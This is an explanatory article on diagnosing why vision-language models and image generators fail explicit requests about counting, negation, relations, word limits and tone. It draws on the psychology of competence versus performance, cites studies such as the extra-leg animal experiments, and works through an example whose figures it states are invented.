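Architecture also affects how much a model can learn from the same data. Thompson and colleagues trained two kinds of network on the same letters, but only the one with separate information about position could count unfamiliar letters while ignoring others. A large VLM might learn the same separation from enough varied examples, or from training to write coordinates.

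More data is most likely to help when it supplies what the model lacks. Correctly labelled pictures can teach the link between a quantity and its word, but only for the numbers they include. For other numbers, examples that show how to count are more useful than examples that show only the total. A child who has learned to count can count 73 chairs without ever having seen a labelled picture of 73 chairs.

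## How can one tell why a system did not follow an explicit request?

A generator that draws nine chairs instead of twelve may have lost the number word, may represent twelve only roughly, or may be following a prior for smaller groups. Researchers can separate these causes by combining several tasks, as psychologists do with children. Some of these tests also work for requests that don't involve number.

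### Unable to comply, or able but not complying

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who once says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who can't understand a Mandarin sentence because they never learned the language lacks competence.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers need this distinction when they compare machines with people. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. But when they only watch a puppet show, they look longer at an object that floats in mid-air, so poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to learn speech only because of their vocal tract, so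 researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Firestone's example of a real inability in machines is judging whether two simple shapes are the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still close to guessing after a million. The networks had the same two possible answers as people, and the shapes were easy to see, so he concludes that they lacked the ability. (They were much simpler than today's VLMs.)

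People often say that a model "ignores" a request, which presumes that the model registered the request and could have met it. A subset-knower, a child who knows the meanings of only the first few number words, may hand over three toys when a puppet asks for five. The child doesn't know what "five" means, and so has not ignored it. Even when a model could comply, its failure need not be intentional, because a strong prior or a conflicting instruction is enough to cause it.

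Whether a system could comply also depends on the conditions. An adult can count twelve chairs, but not in a fifth of a second. Anyone who claims that a model could have complied should therefore state the conditions, such as "if it had listed the chairs first".

### Five tests

The first two tests below check whether the requirement had any effect, and the other three help identify what went wrong afterwards. If changing the requirement moves the output in the right direction, the model must have registered it. People who can't see a model's internal activity can therefore start with the second test.

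#### Was the requirement registered?

Sometimes the requirement never reaches the model in a usable form. A product may rewrite the prompt or shrink the picture. In *BaseRSI* (2026), a model received a picture of a five-legged wolf as 84 visual tokens, 36 of which covered the legs. A more detailed view supplied 2,124 tokens. If the requirement did arrive, researchers can train a probe to read it from the model's activity or ask a language model to repeat it.

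A positive result shows that the model still had the requirement at that point, but not that the model used it. For example, large number words reach Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium but don't control how many objects it draws.

A negative result from a probe rules out very little. The evidence is stronger when two different requests reach the model as identical input, for example because software cut off the end of a long prompt. The model then cannot respond to the difference.

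#### Does changing it move the output in the right direction?

Researchers change only the requirement and keep everything else the same, including the starting noise of a diffusion model. If requests for more chairs usually produce more chairs, the model is not relying on its prior alone. It may still be imprecise, or its prior may pull the number up or down.

If changing the requirement doesn't change the output, the requirement has no influence under those conditions. If the output changes in no consistent direction, the number word has an effect, but the system isn't treating it as a quantity, as with the generators that arranged dots in the shape of an 8. The requested numbers have to be far enough apart, since even a system that estimates well will often fail to draw more objects for thirteen than for twelve.

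#### Can the system recognise a correct output?

Wynn used sheep cards to test whether children could pick out a set they had failed to produce. Researchers can likewise show a model a correct and an incorrect output and ask which one meets the request. If it chooses correctly, it has some grasp of the requirement and can perceive the difference, so the problem is probably in producing the output or putting the answer into words. For instance, Pang and colleagues' small model could often match stones to letters in numbers it could not name.

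If the model fails the recognition question, the problem extends beyond producing the output, unless the question is difficult for some other reason. The incorrect option should be close to the correct one, because a rough estimate is enough to tell twelve chairs from six.

A recognition test has to use the system that produced the output. If a separate vision-language model picks the right picture, this shows nothing about the generator. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by having the generator match number words to pictures.

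#### Does another answer format or an aid restore success?

A model that misses a request might succeed with an aid, such as being able to list the objects, choose from several answers or see a running word count. Success shows that the model has the abilities it still had to use itself, but not whether it has those the aid supplied. GPT-4.1 did its own counting when it wrote a countdown number before each word, whereas a program that marks forty positions in the starting noise does the counting for the model.

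Further training doesn't count as an aid, because the model may acquire the missing ability from it. An aid's failure rules out only the obstacle that the aid was meant to remove. Researchers also have to repeat the test for each model, since a repair that corrected some of Qwen's counting errors did much less for Gemma's.

#### Does a prior override the request?

Researchers compare cases where the usual answer is right with cases where it is wrong. If the errors cluster on the usual answer, and become rarer when the researchers remove whatever triggers it, random miscounting can't be the main cause. The model may still be unable to count, though, because a strong prior toward the usual answer can mask poor counting. If the errors don't cluster this way, that prior is probably not responsible.

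### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A VLM is given 1,000 photographs of dining tables with five to nine chairs and has to state the number of chairs in each. It gets 600 right and 400 wrong. Of the wrong answers, 300 are "six", perhaps because dining tables often have six chairs.

The researchers train a probe on other photographs and find that it reads the right number for 750 of these 1,000. It beats the model by 15 percentage points, so one might conclude that the model usually had the right number and failed to report it. But the probe could have been right on anywhere from 38% to 100% of the photographs that the model got wrong, depending on where its own errors fell. The researchers therefore have to separate the two groups:

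| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (600) | 590 | 10 |
| Model wrong (400) | 160 | 240 |

Of the 400 photographs the model answered incorrectly, the probe gave the true number for 160, or 40%. Always guessing the most common true number would have been right for 110, or 28%. The model's activity therefore contains some information about the number of chairs, but the probe usually can't recover the exact count.

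The researchers then run the other tests on the same 400 photographs. The estimator in the last column has a coefficient of variation of 0.15.

| Test | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Add two chairs to the picture | Answer rises in 204 cases, falls in 36, stays the same in 160 | Equal rises and falls if the added chairs had no effect |
| Pick the picture with eight chairs; the other has six | 90% right | Estimator: 91% |
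| Pick the picture with eight chairs; the other has seven | 73% right | Estimator: 73% |
| List every chair and its position, then give the total | 260 right | 40 right when asked the original question again |
| Remove the table but keep the chairs | 150 right, 60 answers of "six" | 0 right, 300 answers of "six" with the table |

When the answer changes after the researchers add chairs, it rises 85% of the time, so the model uses the picture. It recognises eight chairs about as accurately as a person estimating, which is not accurate enough for an exact count. Listing the chairs corrects 260 answers. Some of these would have changed anyway, because the researchers selected photographs that the model had got wrong, but asking again corrects only 40.

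Removing the table eliminates most of the "six" answers, so the prior caused many of them. But 250 answers are still wrong, and 190 of those give a number other than six. Apart from the prior's influence, the system mostly estimates the number rather than counting exactly.

When this model answers immediately, it estimates the number of chairs roughly, and its estimate leans towards six. It can usually count them if it lists them first, so its errors don't mean that it ignores the chairs or can't count them. The easiest remedy is to ask for a list. If listing had failed too, the model might have needed more training or a different way of processing the picture.

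### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) report a real case of prior override in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They used an image editor to add one leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They then asked five VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had. The models had answered every counting question correctly on a sample of unaltered pictures of animals and other familiar subjects.

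The researchers also showed the altered animals to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds.

| Viewer | Right about altered animals | Gave the usual number |
|---|---|---|
| People, 0.2 seconds | 50% | 34% |
| People, 0.5 seconds | 70% | 18% |
| People, 1 second | 83% | 14% |
| People, 2 seconds | 94% | 5% |
| Five VLMs | 2% | 94% |

Firestone recommends testing people under machine-like limits, and a very short glance is one such limit. People given only a short glance behaved more like the models, because they also fell back on the usual number, but they still did far better than the models. Newer models have since replaced all five VLMs.

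*BaseRSI* gives an example of a model's reasoning about a three-legged bird: "The animal is a bird (rhea), which has two legs."

#### Did the models have the right count?

To test whether a VLM detects the extra leg, Vo and colleagues trained probes on a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, to distinguish four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. The probes were 95% accurate on the vision encoder's output and 89% accurate on the language model's last layer. The full model was 50% accurate because it answered "four" for nearly every picture.

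These figures cover all the test pictures, not just the ones the model got wrong. But the model's results imply that about half the animals had five legs, and nearly all its errors were on those animals. Even if the last-layer probe made all its mistakes on five-legged animals, it would have been right on roughly 78% of them. The probe's accuracy on the pictures the model got wrong must therefore have been high too.

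Two doubts remain about whether the language model overrides a correct count. An image editor had added the extra legs in both the test pictures and the thousands of pictures used to train the probes, so the probes may have detected traces of editing. The small VLM also had trouble when no prior could override the count. It could tell four plain rectangles from five only 66% of the time, although a probe did so almost perfectly.

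The models also did badly at recognition. When the researchers placed the original and the altered animal side by side and asked whether they had the same number of legs, the five VLMs correctly answered "no" only 12% of the time. This suggests that they could not detect the difference, but it could also reflect VLMs' tendency to answer "yes", since the right answer was always "no". It would be better to ask which animal has more legs.

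#### What helped

Telling the models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy on the altered animals only from 2.1% to 2.8%. Pointing was more effective. Molmo-72B, a model trained to point, was right 49% of the time overall and 90% of the time when it pointed. Pointing was left to the model, so the questions on which it pointed may have been easier, but the result shows that a VLM can count these legs.

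Vo and colleagues also gave two models a pair of labelled examples and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, but every altered animal had exactly one extra leg, so the model could have added one to the usual number without counting the legs. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only to 8%, so weakening the prior was not enough to make this model count correctly.

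### Do newer models still do this?

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. Some alterations added parts, such as two extra ears on a rabbit, and others removed them. The models chose from four answers, mostly without reasoning first.

The models were right about 91.6% of the ordinary pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones. People, whose answers the researchers combined by majority vote, scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures, which accounts for 77% of their errors on those pictures. Their 49.5% is much better than the 2% in Vo and colleagues' study, but the pictures were different, and guessing among four answers would be right 25% of the time.

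A rough calculation can separate the effect of the prior from ordinary miscounting. Suppose a model looks at the parts in a share w of the pictures and recalls the usual number in the rest. When it looks, it is right with probability c. Then

accuracy on ordinary pictures = (1 − w) + w × c

accuracy on altered pictures = w × c

The difference between the two is 1 − w, or 0.42 with the averages above, so w = 0.58 and c = 0.495/0.58, or about 0.85. The models would then be recalling the usual number for 42% of the pictures and miscounting about 15% of the time when they did look. The 42% is close to the 39% of altered pictures for which they gave the usual number. The calculation averages over 16 models and assumes that a model either looks fully or not at all, but it suggests that the prior caused most of these errors and poor counting caused some.

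Several aids helped only a little. Warning the models that some pictures were altered raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, reasoning raised it by 3.8 in the four models tested that way, and strengthening the models' attention to the relevant parts raised it by 3.3. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models have the visual evidence but underuse it. Gains this small only weakly support the idea that the models could easily have counted correctly.

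Worked examples give stronger support. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) put labelled pictures of other animals in the prompt. They balanced the answers and mixed ordinary animals with altered ones as far as possible, so a model could not succeed by always adding a leg. With 16 examples, two large Qwen3-VL models became 29 and 33 percentage points more accurate on altered animals, but 6 to 7 points less accurate on ordinary ones. This makes sense if the models began to rely on their own counts, which are less reliable than recalling that a dog has four legs.

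Wang and colleagues also blocked the visual tokens that identified the animal, such as those they could decode as "peacock". Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 41% to 59%, a larger gain than from blocking the same number of random tokens. But examples did not reliably help Qwen3-VL count 8 to 16 plain shapes, which have no usual number. Examples seem to help a model use an ability it already has, but not to give it a new one.

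The prior's influence varies with the type of picture. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 gave the expected answer instead of the correct one for 84.5% of altered counting pictures, 66.3% of altered medical pictures and 14.5% of altered industrial ones.

Image generators can make the same kind of mistake. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. Asking for five plain rings would help show whether it failed because of the logo or because it could not draw five rings.

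### Negation, relations and attributes

It is easy to check whether an image shows a cake without candles, but the request contains no number that researchers can vary. They can instead compare three prompts: "a cake with candles", "a cake without candles" and "a cake". If the "without" prompt produces fewer candles than the "with" prompt, the negation has some effect. If it produces more candles than the plain prompt, mentioning candles has added them. If the plain prompt already produces candles, the model's prior for putting candles on cakes is part of the problem.

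FLUX.1 [schnell] usually drew a cat when Mazur and colleagues asked for a scene without one. A prior is unlikely to explain this, since most rooms have no cat. The generator could also leave the cat out, and did so once they suppressed its internal features for "cat". *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) states in its title that this kind of failure is common.

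*NegT2IBench* (2026) extends the test to attributes and relations, such as a cup that must not be red. It makes some of the statements in a prompt negative without changing their number, so researchers can separate the effect of negation from that of a more complicated prompt. Every named object must still appear, so a generator can't succeed by leaving out the cup.

Image generators have also had difficulty with spatial and social relations. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) asked 169 people to judge DALL-E 2's pictures of 15 basic relations, and they judged only about 22% of the pictures to match the prompt. Today's generators are much better, and an overall score could not show why DALL-E 2 failed. Swapping the roles in a prompt would be more informative. If "a monkey riding a horse" and "a horse riding a monkey" both produce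 a monkey on a horse, the usual arrangement has probably overridden the request. If both prompts produce each arrangement equally often, the generator has not connected word order with who is riding.

When a generator gets an attribute wrong, the type of error narrows down the cause. For the prompt "a red cup on a blue plate", a picture of a blue cup on a red plate suggests that the generator encoded both colours but bound them to the wrong objects. If the plate is white, the generator may have lost the word "blue" or followed a prior for white plates. Prompting for a blue plate on its own would help distinguish these two causes.

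Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Probe*, looked for early signs of such failures in generators including FLUX. When a picture lacked an object or gave it the wrong attributes, the attention linked to the relevant words had often been scattered in the first steps. When one prompt asked for a child surrounded by building blocks, attention for the blocks was scattered and the finished picture had none. A small network given these early patterns predicted the picture's eventual quality score with a correlation above 0.7.

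This could become an easy test of whether a generator has registered an object. So far the evidence is a correlation, and the difficulty of drawing an object might cause both the scattered attention and the poor picture. The test also suits nouns better than numbers, because a number doesn't correspond to a specific area of a picture.

When a request combines several requirements, researchers should test each one alone before they conclude that a model can't meet it. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), a survey of negation, counting and spatial relations in image generators, describes the decline in performance on combined requirements as "submultiplicative". If a generator got the number right half the time and the negation right half the time, and the two were independent, it would get both right in 25% of pictures. Submultiplicative performance would be lower than that.

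### Instructions for written text

The tests work well for length limits. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, averaged about 5,200 words under a 3,000-word limit. It may have misjudged the length, or the instruction to be thorough may have outweighed the limit.

Researchers could first ask the model to state the limit, then change the limit to 1,500 and 6,000 words. If the average length stayed near 5,200 words, the limit would have little influence. If the average changed with the limit but was always about 75% above it, the model would be using the limit and misjudging length. In that case, it should also have trouble telling which of two finished texts is under 3,000 words.

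If a model exceeds a word limit because it can't keep track of length, giving it a running word count would fix the problem. If it still exceeded the limit with the count, but stopped once researchers removed an instruction to be thorough, that instruction would be the more likely cause.

A model can represent an instruction internally and still fail to follow it. Llama 3.1 70B stores and uses the requested length of a sentence, yet its longer sentences are often the wrong length. The near misses that Vasileva found in newer models suggest the same thing.

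Asking a model why it broke an instruction cannot replace these tests. GLM-4-9B-Chat, for example, tended to report the requested word count regardless of how many words it had written.

### Requests about tone and style

Some requests are easy to check but have no scale. An answer is either in French or not, but researchers can still compare the output with and without the instruction. A request for a "warm" letter is harder to check because people may disagree about whether the letter is warm. If they do, it isn't clear that the model failed.

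Researchers can still test for direction by asking the model for a warmer version and having people choose between the two letters without knowing which is which. But disagreement between the judges limits what such a test can show. Suppose two judges agree on 70% of the pairs. If each judge is independently right with probability p, then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.70

which gives p ≈ 0.82. Even a model that made every letter warmer on request would score only 82% with a single judge. A score of 75% could then reflect a model that nearly always responds to the request.

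This calculation assumes that one letter in each pair is warmer. If the judges mean different things by "warm", there is no true answer for p to measure. A user can avoid this problem by asking instead for things people can check, such as using the reader's first name and thanking them for their help. The tests can then show whether the model did those things, but not whether the letter has the tone the user wanted.
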